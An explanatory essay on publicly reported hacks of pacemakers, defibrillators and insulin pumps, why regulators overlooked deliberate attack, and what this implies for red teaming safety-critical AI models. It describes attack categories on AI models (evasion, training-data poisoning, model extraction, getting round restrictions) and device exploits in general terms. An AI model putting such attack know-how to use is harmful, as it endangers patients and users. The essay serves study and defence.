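# What implantable device hacking teaches about adversarial review of AI systems

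## Medical implants, deliberate attack and adversarial review: the background

An implantable device is a powered medical device that sits wholly or partly inside the body. The best-known kinds are pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, which correct the rhythm of the heart. Insulin pumps are usually grouped with them, although only the tubing passes through the skin. Medical experts and engineers design these devices to cope with worn wires, flat batteries and stray radio noise, but had mostly not planned for deliberate interference. Since 2008, when academic researchers sent an unauthorised command to a defibrillator in a laboratory, outsiders have shown several times that a stranger could interfere with such a device on purpose.

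AI developers now face a similar problem. Radiologists help build models that read scans, and automotive engineers build models that steer cars. Such a model may do well in every trial and still fail when somebody deliberately attacks it. In an adversarial review, people examine a system by trying to make it fail as an attacker would.

### What the devices do and why they have radios

A pacemaker treats a slow heartbeat by sending the heart small electrical pulses. A defibrillator can do the same, but it can also deliver high-energy pulses to stop a life-threatening rhythm, according to NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung research institute. It monitors the heart continuously and delivers pulses automatically. Doctors implant between one and two million cardiac implantable electronic devices (CIEDs) worldwide each year, according to Lappegård and Moe's *Remote Monitoring of CIEDs* (2021).

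An insulin pump delivers fast-acting insulin through a tube under the skin, replacing the injections that people with diabetes would otherwise give themselves. Some pumps work with a glucose sensor that transmits its readings by radio.

Heart devices were first given radios so that doctors could change their settings after surgery. A patient's condition changes over the years, and nobody wants to operate again to adjust a pulse rate. According to *The Magnificent Century of Cardiothoracic Surgery Part 8*, doctors could alter most pacing settings by radio from outside the body by the mid-1970s. They use a device programmer, a specialised computer that reads an implant's records and changes its settings. In the classic arrangement, the clinician holds a wand, wired to the programmer, within inches of the patient's chest.

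Follow-up visits were a second reason to put radios in implants. Patients commonly came to hospital once or twice a year so that staff could check the battery, the wires to the heart and any abnormal rhythms, and these visits became a burden as the number of patients grew. US regulators approved the first home monitoring system in 2000. The implant sends data to a box in the bedroom or living room, which passes them to a server where the clinic can read them. Some newer implants use the patient's own phone instead of the box. Lappegård and Moe cite studies in which home monitoring detected failing wires early and, in rural areas, reduced the number of unnecessary shocks from defibrillators. Patients would lose these benefits if the radio were removed to keep attackers out.

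For a long time the home link only carried data out. As of 2019, according to *Remote Control of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, changing a setting still required trained staff at the bedside with a programmer. Experts can now do this remotely. Prasad, Tietz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical experience with remote programming of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, counted 38,943 sessions between April 2022 and April 2025 in which a distant expert viewed or operated a programmer made by the German company Biotronik. The expert had control in 93% of sessions, though the clinician beside the patient could take it back at any time. The paper, most of whose authors work for Biotronik, reported no harm to patients, but it studied uptake and satisfaction, not resistance to attack.

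More machines now stand between the cardiologist and the patient's heart, and *Security Challenges For Medical Devices*, a review article for computer scientists, describes what could go wrong at each. An attacker who controlled the pacemaker could harm the patient directly, while one who controlled the device programmer could replace the settings the cardiologist chose. An attacker could do harm even through a home monitor that only reports data, because false readings might lead the cardiologist to choose the wrong settings.

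### Safety and security

*Security Challenges For Medical Devices* distinguishes safety from security, two terms people often use interchangeably. Safety protects the patient from the device, and security protects the device from its surroundings. An artificial hip raises many safety questions but no security questions of this kind, because it contains no software. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent instead, with safety covering harm that nobody meant and security covering harm that somebody is trying to cause. I think most engineers would find that the second distinction works better for AI, because a person can misuse a working model without damaging it.

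Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message sent down a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message by a public formula. If noise garbles the message, the number no longer matches and the receiver knows to discard it. But an enemy who rewrites the message can calculate a new checksum to match. To stop the enemy, the sender and receiver need a number that depends on a secret key only they share. The checksum works very well against noise, but the receiver can't learn anything about tampering from any amount of evidence about noise.

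Medical devices face the same two kinds of threat, unintentional and intentional. In the late 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether devices may go on sale, learned that anti-theft gates in shops could make an implanted nerve stimulator jolt its wearer. The gates were an unintentional threat, meaning a source of harm that no one intended. An intentional threat is a person or system that tries to make the device fail or serve another purpose. *Medical Devices* (2012), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines both kinds, and its definitions apply to AI with little change.

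A threat is any circumstance or event that could do harm, such as a stranger sending commands to an insulin pump or someone altering a scan before a diagnostic model processes it. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. For example, the pump may be unable to check who sent a command, and the model may change its answer after an alteration too slight for a radiologist to notice. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. In these examples, the harm is the damage from a wrong insulin dose or a missed tumour, and the likelihood is the chance that someone attempts the attack and succeeds.

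When GAO wrote, there had been four laboratory demonstrations against devices and no known attack on a patient, so its nine experts had little data for judging how likely an attack was. About half of them worried most about unauthorised access or about attacks that overwhelm a device or drain its battery. One ranked malicious software among the greatest threats, having found that a device would accept counterfeit firmware (the software built into it). Others thought such software would be hard to install. Disagreements like these at least become explicit in a threat model, which is a written account of who might attack, what they want, what they can reach and what stops them.

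Security measures can also create safety problems. Several of GAO's experts pointed out that strict checks on who may adjust a pacemaker could lock out an emergency-room doctor, and that extra protection uses power from a small battery. Weighing these risks against the risk of attack takes both a cardiologist and a security specialist. Lin and colleagues note a similar tradeoff in AI, where training a model to resist attack may make it less accurate on ordinary cases.

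### Models that can injure people

A domain expert is trained in the field where a system will be used, such as cardiology or radiology, but not in attacking systems. A safety-critical model is an AI model whose wrong output can injure or kill. When domain experts build one, they typically decide what the model should predict, choose and label the examples it learns from, and judge whether its answers are good enough. This work takes expertise, but it doesn't require the security mindset, which is the habit of looking for ways to make a system fail.

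In image diagnosis, a model marks suspicious areas on a scan, and a doctor acts on the marks or on their absence. FDA has also cleared the iLet Dosing Decision Software for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes. Its algorithm calculates the insulin dose and itself commands the pump to deliver it. FDA's announcement uses the term "algorithm" rather than "AI", but an AI model in that position would plainly be safety-critical. In driving, a vision model identifies signs, lanes and obstacles, and the car moves accordingly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, cites cases in which altered images led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs and caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes.

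Their classification of attacks is long, but the main intentional threats to a safety-critical model fit on four lines:

- Manipulated inputs (evasion): an attacker alters what goes into a finished model so that it gives a wrong answer.
- Corrupted training data (poisoning): an attacker adds or changes training examples so that the model learns the wrong thing.
- Theft (extraction and other privacy attacks): an attacker obtains the model's inner details or the private records behind it.
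- Misuse: a user gets round the developer's restrictions to obtain harmful output.

These categories of attack do not matter equally for every system. Vassilev and colleagues treat misuse as a problem chiefly of generative models, which write text or make images. It matters less for a tumour detector, which has few restrictions to get round. Theft of a model can be more than a commercial loss, because an attacker who knows a model's internals can mount stronger attacks on it. The list leaves out ordinary break-ins to the computers on which a model runs, which Vassilev and colleagues deliberately assign to conventional cybersecurity. Such break-ins could also lead to false results that harm patients.

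Some attacks may pass for accidents. The FDA's draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), warns that a model's performance can drift as patient populations and disease patterns change. Its cybersecurity chapter also lists drift as something an attacker might cause by gradually shifting the input data. Staff who watch only the error rate could see the same rise in both cases and mistake an attack for a change in the patients.

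### Four ways to examine a system

Most testing of a medical model is validation, which FDA's draft describes in detail. The manufacturer tests the model on data independent of the training data, sets the criteria for success beforehand, and keeps the test data from the developers so that they cannot tune the model to it. For imaging tools, the main evidence usually comes from a reader study, in which the intended users, such as radiologists, interpret cases using the tool. The manufacturer also breaks the results down by factors such as sex, age and scanner brand. This testing covers foreseeable changes in the input, but nobody in a reader study is trying to produce a wrong diagnosis. FDA covers attackers in a separate cybersecurity chapter, where it recommends at least penetration testing and fuzz testing (feeding the software malformed input).

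An audit checks whether people's actions and the controls they put in place follow established policies and procedures. It can reveal that a manufacturer ignored its own rules. But if those rules don't cover deliberate attacks, passing the audit is little evidence that a device can withstand one.

Penetration testing and red teaming are both forms of adversarial review, and they differ mainly in breadth. A penetration tester tries to break into a defined target by technical means. A red team plays a particular adversary and may combine several routes, including deceiving staff or walking into a building. The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy. The paper then follows it through American simulations of the Soviet Union to the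 National Security Agency's tests of classified computer systems in the 1980s.

| Form | Who does it | The question |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | The developer's test team, with domain experts and intended users | Does the system work for its intended purpose? |
| Audit | Auditors or compliance reviewers | Did people follow the rules, and are the controls adequate? |
| Penetration testing | Security specialists | Can someone break into this part? |
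| Red teaming | A mixed team acting as a chosen adversary | Could this adversary reach its goal by any route? |

Usage in AI is looser than the table suggests, and specialists disagree about what red teaming is for. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, treat the imitation of real adversaries as its defining feature. Majumdar and colleagues object to treating it as strictly adversarial. They want lawyers, ethicists and domain specialists to join a wider, collaborative inquiry into what the developers did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in the real world. That inquiry is worthwhile, but much of it concerns unintentional threats, so a developer who needs to know about attackers should not accept it as a substitute for imitating real adversaries.

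Both groups do agree that current practice is too narrow. Many AI red teams question a model and record its bad answers but don't test the surrounding software. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional cybersecurity red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning the system for weaknesses or breaking in by conventional means. Published papers may be a poor guide to what commercial teams do. An attacker who wants a false diagnosis can attack the model or the computer that displays its result, and will presumably choose whichever is easier.

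A developer who orders "red teaming" may therefore receive anything from a few days of trick questions to an imitation of a determined criminal group. The developer has to specify whether the reviewers will be domain experts who know which errors can kill, security specialists who know how to cause such errors, or a mixture. The developer also has to specify when the review starts. Majumdar and colleagues argue for starting before anyone has built the model, while the basic design is still open to challenge. They also accept that an organisation need not fix every problem a red team finds, so the developer has to decide who may leave a known problem unfixed and whether the reviewers can stop a release.

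## What researchers showed they could do to defibrillators, pacemakers and insulin pumps

Between 2008 and 2026, outside researchers read private data from implants and insulin pumps, changed their settings and made them deliver treatment that nobody had prescribed. They worked in laboratories and on conference stages, mostly on one or two devices at a time. Their results are good evidence that such attacks are possible, but much weaker evidence of how often anyone will try them.

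### The defibrillator study of 2008

*Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, 2008) reports what GAO counts as the first of these demonstrations. The researchers tested a single model of defibrillator, which had gone on sale in 2003. They tested it on a bench rather than in a patient, with their equipment within centimetres of it. They tried three kinds of adversary: one who had obtained a commercial device programmer, one who could only listen in with radio equipment, and one who could also transmit with home-made equipment.

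All of these adversaries could read private data, including the patient's name and medical history, but the eavesdropper could do nothing more. Those with the programmer or the home-made transmitter could also change the device's settings, change or switch off its therapies, and command a shock. Doctors use this shock to set off a dangerous rhythm under controlled conditions and check that the defibrillator stops it. The researchers could therefore cause a shock without making the device malfunction, by requesting an ordinary medical function they had no right to use.

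In the Associated Press report *Insulin pumps, monitors vulnerable to hacking*, Robertson (2011) traces the result to the defibrillator's design: it sent its data unencrypted and accepted commands from unauthorised equipment. An attacker could also have run down its battery. GAO's summary mentions only a command sent with the matching wand and programmer, which makes the study sound like the misuse of a hospital machine. The home-made transmitter is more worrying, because hospitals can't prevent that attack by locking up their programming devices.

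The researchers deliberately left out details that could have helped a reader attack patients, and most later researchers also held something back. This protects patients, but it also keeps other scientists from fully checking the work from the published paper, so confirmation from a manufacturer or a government agency matters more here than it would in most fields.

### Insulin pumps in 2010 and 2011

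The other three demonstrations on GAO's list were against insulin pumps. In 2010 an academic team stopped a pump from working properly, and in 2011 two security experts separately changed the amount of insulin a pump dispensed. For the 2010 case, GAO cites *A Review of the Security of Insulin Pump Infusion Systems*, by Klonoff, Paul and Kohno.

In *Hijacking an insulin pump*, Li, Raghunathan and Jha (2011) describe their own academic attack from the same period, which may or may not be the one GAO had in mind. In the laboratory, they listened to the radio traffic of a popular system that measures glucose and delivers insulin, impersonated parts of the system, and altered the treatment. They needed only public information and off-the-shelf hardware. They proposed two defences that their analysis suggested could reduce the risk. One was a code that changes with every message, so that a recorded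 command is useless later. The other was to send signals through the patient's body rather than through the air.

Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, tested his own equipment and presented the results in August 2011. According to Robertson, he found that he could make his pump respond to a stranger's remote control from within a couple of hundred feet. He also made two different glucose monitors keep displaying old readings, which could lead a patient who trusted them to take the wrong dose. Radcliffe said this attack on the monitors might work from half a mile away with a powerful enough antenna, but that seems to have been an estimate. He had tested only one brand of pump and refused to name any of the makers. Three weeks later, Associated Press' *Insulin pump maker identified after hacking talk* (2011) named Medtronic as the pump's maker. A Medtronic spokeswoman called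 the risk of deliberate manipulation extremely low and said the company knew of no attacks outside research.

At a Miami conference in October 2011, Barnaby Jack, a researcher at the antivirus company McAfee, took control of a Medtronic insulin pump from up to 300 feet (about 90 metres) away. The Washington Times (2011) reported that he could keep the pump dispensing until it was empty. A full reservoir holds about 300 units of insulin, and the newspaper put the dose that would kill most people at 20 units. Medtronic confirmed that it made the pump. Jack later claimed, in ABC News' *Can Your Insulin Pump Be Hacked?* (2012), that he could do this to any pump within range without knowing its identification number. If so, an attacker would not need to learn anything about a particular victim first. But his public demonstration covered only one company's product, so "any pump" probably means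 any pump of the vulnerable kind.

GAO gives distances of 100 feet and about 300 feet for two of the demonstrations but doesn't say which researchers achieved them. The longer distance fits Jack's demonstration. The Washington Times called his antenna ordinary, but CardioSource WorldNews' *Hack Attacks* (2012) described a stage demonstration on a mannequin in which the 300-foot range came from a high-gain antenna six feet long. An antenna that size would be hard to carry through a hospital unnoticed. But range depends on the attacker's equipment as well as on the pump, and an attacker in the next aeroplane seat would not need to reach nearly as far.

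### Newer implants and the machines around them

Designers had some time to respond before the next major academic study, *On the (in)security of the latest generation implantable cardiac defibrillators* (Marin et al., 2016), which examined a more recent and widely used defibrillator. The device communicates with its programmer over two to five metres, which removes the need for a wand but also lets an attacker stand further away. The manufacturer kept the radio protocol (the rules by which the implant and the programmer exchange messages) private, but Marin and colleagues worked it out in full with inexpensive equipment and without examining the devices' internals.

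The 2016 team found that the manufacturer had tried to disguise the data, a measure earlier researchers had not seen in an implant, but they got past it. They read private information, interfered with the device's availability, and gave evidence that other attacks could endanger a patient. The 2016 paper is therefore weaker evidence of direct harm than the 2008 one, in which Halperin's team commanded a shock, but stronger evidence that an attack can work from a distance and at low cost.

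CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, describes flaws that the security company MedSec found in pacemakers formerly sold by St. Jude Medical. An attacker could bypass the pacemakers' check on who was sending commands, or drain the battery by repeatedly waking the radio. Some models also sent patient information unencrypted. CISA judged that an attacker would need to be highly skilled and within radio range. A separate security firm verified that Abbott's new firmware reduced the problem, which makes this one of the better-confirmed cases. *ICD and Pacemaker Ecosystems Vulnerable to Hacks* (Mezher, 2017) reports that in summer 2017 the security firm WhiteScope said it had found weaknesses in the pacemaker and defibrillator systems of four major makers.

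SINTEF's *Security testing of the pacemaker ecosystem* (2020), from a Norwegian research institute, describes how two researchers, Lie and Bour, tested Biotronik's home monitoring unit, which sits by the patient's bed. Lie found that units no longer in use could still provide a way to contact the company's servers. Bour found that the unit and the server did not properly verify each other's identity. Biotronik replied in its *Vulnerability Disclosure* that the unit cannot by design send commands to an implant, so nobody could use it to reprogram one and harm the patient directly. This is a fair answer, but it leaves open the indirect harm that false readings could do. It also doesn't cover the device programmers that remote experts have operated over a network since 2022.

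In July 2025, Medtronic disclosed that an outside researcher had found vulnerabilities in its MyCareLink home monitor (Medtronic, 2025). It released the last of the fixes in May 2026. In December 2025, Medtronic reported four vulnerabilities in CareLink, the web system clinics use to follow patients' pacemakers and defibrillators. The company had taken a copy of that system to a security conference and let outsiders try to hack it.

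In the newest result, *Hacket pacemaker* (Jørgenrud, 2026) reports that Shayan Alinejad and Kristian Karlsen, two master's students at the Norwegian university NTNU, got round the restrictions in the manufacturer's software and gained control of the firmware in a Biotronik pacemaker. Marie Moe, a cybersecurity researcher, once had that same pacemaker implanted. *Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker* (Laskov, 2026), a short blog summary, adds that the pacemaker could not check who was changing its settings or firmware, and that the attacks worked from close by. The students also studied the ICS 3000, a pacemaker programmer that Biotronik says reached hospitals between 2001 and 2012. Newer models may well be better protected, but patients keep a pacemaker for years, so flaws in older designs remain relevant while people still have them implanted.

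*Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* (Bird, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and its partners, describes an attack on the measurements that an insulin system depends on. The researchers connected a commercial glucose sensor to an open-source dosing algorithm and a computer model of a patient. Pumps supplied the sensor with real glucose solution that followed the simulated patient's blood sugar. When the researchers replaced the true readings with higher ones, the algorithm worked as designed but recommended too much insulin. The average gap between the sensor's readings and the true value rose from 3.6% to 18.8%. The experiment consisted of three runs with one virtual patient and one meal, and the attack lapsed occasionally, letting true readings through.

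### Brain implants

The public evidence is thinner for brain implants. *Security of implantable medical devices with wireless connections*, a review article, reports that Marin and colleagues directly tested a real neurostimulator, an implant that sends electrical pulses to nerves or the brain, and found serious vulnerabilities in its private radio protocols.

More recent work covers brain–computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a machine. *NERVE Attacks* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes 17 new attacks on interfaces that use AI, some of which could expose neural data or take control of a connected device. Its abstract mentions no implant, and many such interfaces are headsets worn outside the skull, so the work is not evidence of an attack on a brain implant. It does show how much software now lies between the brain and the machine. A companion note, *Hitting a NERVE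 with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (Madhavapeddy, 2026), reports that the team's first attempt, in 2022, found more than 300 vulnerabilities.

### The public cases by date

Most of these designs depended on at least one of three assumptions, whether or not anyone wrote them down. The first, *closeness*, is that no hostile person will get within range. The second, *secrecy*, is that no outsider will work out the private protocol. The third, *honest users*, is that whoever sends a properly formed command or reading is the patient, the clinician or genuine equipment. The classification below is an interpretation of the published results. A dash means the public summaries give too little detail to tell.

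| Date | Device | Who found the flaw | Assumption that failed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Defibrillator sold from 2003 | Halperin and colleagues | Secrecy, honest users | GAO examined how FDA had reviewed the device |
| 2010 | Insulin pump | An academic team | Honest users | GAO included the case in its 2012 review |
| 2011 | Glucose monitor and insulin pump | Li and colleagues | Secrecy, honest users | The authors proposed two defences |
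| August 2011 | Medtronic insulin pump, two glucose monitors | Jay Radcliffe | Honest users | Medtronic called the risk extremely low |
| October 2011 | Medtronic insulin pump | Barnaby Jack | Closeness, honest users | Medtronic said it was informing patients and evaluating encryption |
| 2016 | Newer defibrillator | Marin and colleagues | Closeness, secrecy, honest users | The authors proposed countermeasures |
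| June 2017 | Heart device systems of four makers | WhiteScope | – | – |
| August 2017 | Abbott (St. Jude) pacemakers | MedSec | Honest users | New firmware and a recall |
| By 2018 | Neurostimulator | Marin and colleagues | Secrecy | – |
| March 2019 | Medtronic heart devices using the Conexus radio protocol | Outside researchers | Honest users | US agencies issued warnings |
| 2019–2020 | Biotronik home monitor | Lie and Bour | Secrecy, honest users | Biotronik said the unit could not reprogram an implant |
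| July 2025 | Medtronic home monitor | An outside researcher | – | Final fixes in May 2026 |
| December 2025 | Medtronic monitoring network | Researchers at a conference | – | Medtronic fixed the flaws that month |
| September 2026 | Glucose sensor in an automated insulin system | Bird and colleagues | Honest users | The authors called for better regulation and design |
| October 2026 | Biotronik pacemaker | Alinejad and Karlsen | Secrecy, honest users | The students were awaiting their thesis result |

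The list is probably incomplete. AAMCNews' *Exposing vulnerabilities*, an overview from the Association of American Medical Colleges, describes two more cases. In 2012, a hacker showed that a laptop could make a pacemaker deliver a lethal shock. In 2018, a manufacturer temporarily shut down part of its network after hackers had manipulated a pacemaker.

The assumption that users are honest has failed most often, in products from several companies over 18 years. The assumption that an attacker must be close to the device has held up better. The attack in the 2008 study required a distance of a few centimetres, and the 2026 pacemaker attack was also carried out at close range.

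### How much a laboratory attack can prove

A sample of one device is less of a problem here than in a medical trial, because the units of a given model share a design. If one pump accepts a stranger's command, other pumps of the same model and software version very likely will too. But the researchers can't generalise from that model to the market. They chose their targets, often simply because they had one. Radcliffe tested the pump he wore, and the Norwegian students had Moe's old pacemaker. A team that spent a year failing to break into a defibrillator would also find it hard to publish. So nobody can work out from these cases what fraction of devices is vulnerable. WhiteScope's look at four manufacturers comes closest to a survey, but it is one firm's account of its own work.

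Attacking a device is easier in a laboratory in some ways. A device on a bench stays still, and nobody is there to notice a person with an antenna. Once a device is implanted, body tissue can also weaken the radio signal. A pump worn on a belt doesn't have that protection, which is one reason to consider the pump results separately from the implant results.

Manufacturers have mostly replied that the attackers were skilled researchers and that real attacks are unlikely. Robertson quotes an industry representative who considered the risk of a hacked glucose monitor extraordinarily small and the risk of going without one much greater. The representative is surely right about the second risk for most patients. The argument that attacks require skill has become less convincing. Marin's team needed only cheap equipment, and two students got control of a pacemaker for a master's thesis, though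 they worked with a specialist's old implant and had time to study it. Madhavapeddy reports that generative AI makes attacks on brain–computer interfaces easier for people without expertise, and it probably does the same for other devices.

Lack of motive is a better reason to expect few attacks. Dean Sittig, a professor of biomedical informatics, told AAMCNews that hackers have little incentive to go after a single pacemaker unless it belongs to somebody like a national leader. Dick Cheney, the former US vice president, had the wireless functions of his heart implant disabled for fear of such an attack. McAfee's Stuart McClure told The Washington Times that both assassination and a mass attack by terrorists were credible. McAfee sold security products and had an interest in playing the threat up, just as Medtronic had an interest in playing it down, and neither company could point to an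 actual attack.

### Whether any patient has come to harm

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone injuring a patient by deliberately attacking an implant or insulin pump. The clearest official statement is still from 2012, when FDA told GAO that it knew of no such incident. Manufacturers have since made similar statements about particular products, including Biotronik about its home monitor.

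The absence of known attacks is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed one. FDA's injury reporting system relied on hospitals and manufacturers to recognise and report problems, and GAO warned that they might not understand the relevance of security. By April 2012, FDA had used ten problem codes to identify three events related to information security, none involving an active implant. GAO also described significant underreporting of device problems in general. A doctor whose patient's blood sugar has collapsed will think of a missed meal or a faulty pump long before an attacker. Christian Dameff, a doctor who runs simulations of such attacks, told AAMCNews that hacking is often the last thing doctors consider.

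A few attacks could therefore have gone unrecognised, though a large campaign would be much harder to miss. Accidental faults, by contrast, have a long record of causing injuries. Bird and colleagues cite a recent recall of glucose sensors that gave falsely low readings, after reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths. The error was in the opposite direction from the one in the team's experiment, and patients went for days with undetected high blood sugar.

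## Why expert designers and regulators overlooked deliberate attack

Medical device designers and regulators had long worked to prevent accidental faults. By 2012, manufacturers had worked on radio interference for more than ten years, and FDA had issued guidance on such problems for about thirty. They had given far less thought to people who might cause a fault on purpose. The clearest evidence comes from GAO's review of FDA's files on two devices that researchers had attacked.

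### What FDA checked before two devices went on sale

The audit ran from August 2011 to August 2012. GAO picked eight areas of security practice from national guidelines and international standards, then asked FDA to complete a questionnaire on them for two past reviews and supply the documents. The first review, in 2001, covered the wand and programmer software for the defibrillator that Halperin's team later attacked. The second, in 2006, covered changes that let an insulin pump accept readings from a glucose sensor. Both products went through premarket approval, FDA's most demanding type of review.

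| Control area | What it covers | Did FDA consider unintentional threats? |
|---|---|---|
| Software testing, verification and validation | Checking that software works as designed, including its security features | In part |
| Risk assessment | Judging how severe and how likely each harm is, given the known threats | In part |
| Risk management | Reducing risks throughout development and use | No |
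| Access control | Deciding what each user may do, and blocking the rest | In part |
| Vulnerability and patch management | Finding weaknesses and issuing software fixes | No |
| Technical audit and accountability | Examining activity to see whether the controls work and people follow procedures | No |
| Security-incident response | Detecting a problem, finding its cause, limiting the damage and recording each step | No |
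| Contingency planning | Keeping the device working, or restoring it, after a failure or emergency | In part |

FDA did not consider intentional threats in any of the eight areas.

In the defibrillator file, FDA accepted as access control that only a programmer and wand together could adjust the device, that the wand had to be within inches of it, and that the equipment was available only on prescription, for use in health care facilities. These conditions make an accidental change unlikely, but Halperin's team later changed the settings with a home-made transmitter and no programmer. For the pump, FDA reasoned that the patient was the main user, so the device typically needed no access restriction beyond a child lock. When GAO asked about incident response for the defibrillator, FDA took "incident" to mean a manufacturing or device error.

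A lack of published attacks can't be the whole reason FDA overlooked intentional threats. Both reviews took place before anyone had published an attack, but GAO also examined a defibrillator that FDA reviewed in 2012, after the 2008 study and the insulin pump demonstrations. In that review, FDA looked harder at software testing than before and added a fifth area, risk management. It still did not consider intentional threats, and it could show no evidence of fuzz testing.

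GAO warned that its results do not generalise, because it had documents for only three devices. It had also chosen two of them because researchers had already broken into them. But FDA officials described the agency's practice more broadly, saying that at the time of the two earlier reviews it did not generally consider intentional threats. *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps*, a review article, reports that as of 2016 only 2.13% of medical devices on the market came with a description of their cybersecurity features. That is weak evidence about design, since a maker can build in protection without describing it and many devices contain no computer.

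### Clinical risk and the scalpel

FDA officials told GAO that they focus on the risks most relevant to patients, which they tended to think of as clinical, such as a greater risk of heart failure from having a defibrillator. In 2001 and 2006, they had not thought it reasonable or likely that a malicious person would reprogram a device. They also judged each device by the intended use and setting that its manufacturer defined. For example, they said FDA reviews a scalpel's risks in clinical use but can't control whether a malicious person uses it as a weapon elsewhere.

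This is partly reasonable, because a regulator that demanded protection against every conceivable misuse would never approve anything. But manufacturers can design a pump, unlike a scalpel, to reject commands from unauthorized people. Medicine also had a precedent for designing against malice, which Kevin Fu, a co-author of the 2008 defibrillator study, described in a 2014 guest lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare. In 1982 somebody put cyanide into bottles of the painkiller Tylenol in Chicago pharmacies, and several people died. Within a year, Fu said, Congress had required tamper-evident packaging for over-the-counter medicines.

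FDA also had few people who might have raised the question. In a 2014 Q&A with readers of the technology site Slashdot, Fu estimated that only about two of the agency's tens of thousands of employees focused on security.

The focus on clinical harm continued after the reviews that GAO examined. Manufacturers commonly manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard built around injury to patients. *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* (Jung and Son, 2026) compares the rules in Korea, the United States and the European Union, and argues that a team using only this standard may set aside a threat it has clearly identified because it doesn't expect the threat to injure anyone. This could explain why a team would neglect stolen data or a tampered AI model. It explains less well why one would overlook an attack on the defibrillator,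 since an unwanted shock is an injury.

### Why reports from hospitals did not correct the mistake

The injury reports that manufacturers and hospitals must file once a device is in use could have alerted FDA to the problem, but the people who write them are trained to look for clinical faults. GAO gave the hypothetical example of a patient with chest pain and a faster heart rate. Somebody had recently reprogrammed the device, but the doctor saw no reason to include that in the report. FDA officials said that even with that detail, they would struggle to establish a motive.

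Manufacturers of approved devices must also tell FDA in annual reports about defects described in the scientific literature, if they know of them or reasonably should. GAO read the defibrillator maker's reports for 2008 to 2011 and found references to published work on electromagnetic interference, but nothing about the 2008 attack. The insulin pump reports for 2010 and 2011 did not mention any security problem either. The defibrillator's maker had very likely heard of the study by 2011, so its staff probably did not think of a laboratory attack as a defect.

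*Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* (Kramer, Baker and colleagues, 2012) independently reviewed 1,845 recalls and several years of injury reports in FDA's public databases, and found only one event specifically connected to security or privacy. A monitoring system had sent a heart patient's data to a practice that no longer treated the patient. Between 2009 and 2011, however, the US Department of Veterans Affairs counted 142 malware infections in its own hospitals, affecting 207 medical devices. One infection forced a hospital to move patients elsewhere.

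The two counts measure different things. Veterans Affairs recorded infections whether or not they hurt anybody, and it found them in hospital equipment such as scanners, not in implants. All were ordinary computer viruses, not written to attack medical devices. Still, the comparison shows how many infections could occur without FDA learning of them. Kramer and colleagues thought that clinicians without security training were unlikely to tell an infected computer from a slow one. As a test, one of the team reported a software vulnerability in an external defibrillator to FDA, and the report took nine months to appear in the database.

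Even with better reporting, past injuries would have been a poor guide to deliberate attacks. In the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, Fu said that much of the device industry thinks statistically, using a device's past performance to predict its future. This works for a wire that wears out at a steady rate, but an attacker can leave a weakness alone for years and then use it on many devices at once. Fu's example was Apple's Mac, which had almost no malware until the Flashback program infected more than half a million machines. According to Jung and Son, a security incident in the United States still enters the compulsory reporting system only if it shows up as harm to a patient.

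### The security mindset

Two months before Halperin's team presented its attack, the security expert Bruce Schneier offered an explanation for poor security in medical devices, voting machines and payment cards. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), he argued that engineers think about how to make things work, while security specialists think about how to make them fail. He gave the example of a toy ant farm he had once opened with a friend. It came with a card to post to the company, which would then send the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote on the card.

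The designers of the early pumps had made sure that a patient's remote control worked, but had apparently not asked who else might send the same signal. When Fu asked physicians about the command that makes a defibrillator deliver a test shock, they did not seem to understand authentication, which means checking who sent a command. *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, similarly criticizes researchers who ask how a safety proposal will work but not how it will fail.

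Several commenters on Schneier's essay objected to his contrast, pointing out that good engineers think about failure all the time. They were right. The FDA files show that the manufacturers had tested for interference, lost power and broken communication. Another commenter, Pat Cahalan, drew a more useful distinction between natural failures and those caused by an intelligent opponent. Cahalan added that it is often better to listen to the engineer, because natural failures can be far more common than malicious ones. Natural failures have been far more common in medical devices.

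FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017) to Abbott, which had taken over St. Jude Medical, provides an example of the difference. St. Jude's home monitor was supposed to open its network ports, the channels it uses to exchange data, only to authorised interfaces. The company's tests confirmed that the ports opened for an authorised interface, but the test procedures did not require checking that they stayed closed to an unauthorised one. Ordinary use would never have revealed the omission, because a patient's data would have arrived correctly either way.

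Someone at St. Jude had evidently thought about strangers, because the written requirement contained the word "only", but the testers checked just half of that requirement. An inspector could find the gap by comparing the requirement with the test, without any special talent for imagining attacks. This matters because Schneier suspected that the security mindset is harder to teach than technical knowledge, although he admired a university course that tried to teach it, by Tadayoshi Kohno, another co-author of the defibrillator study.

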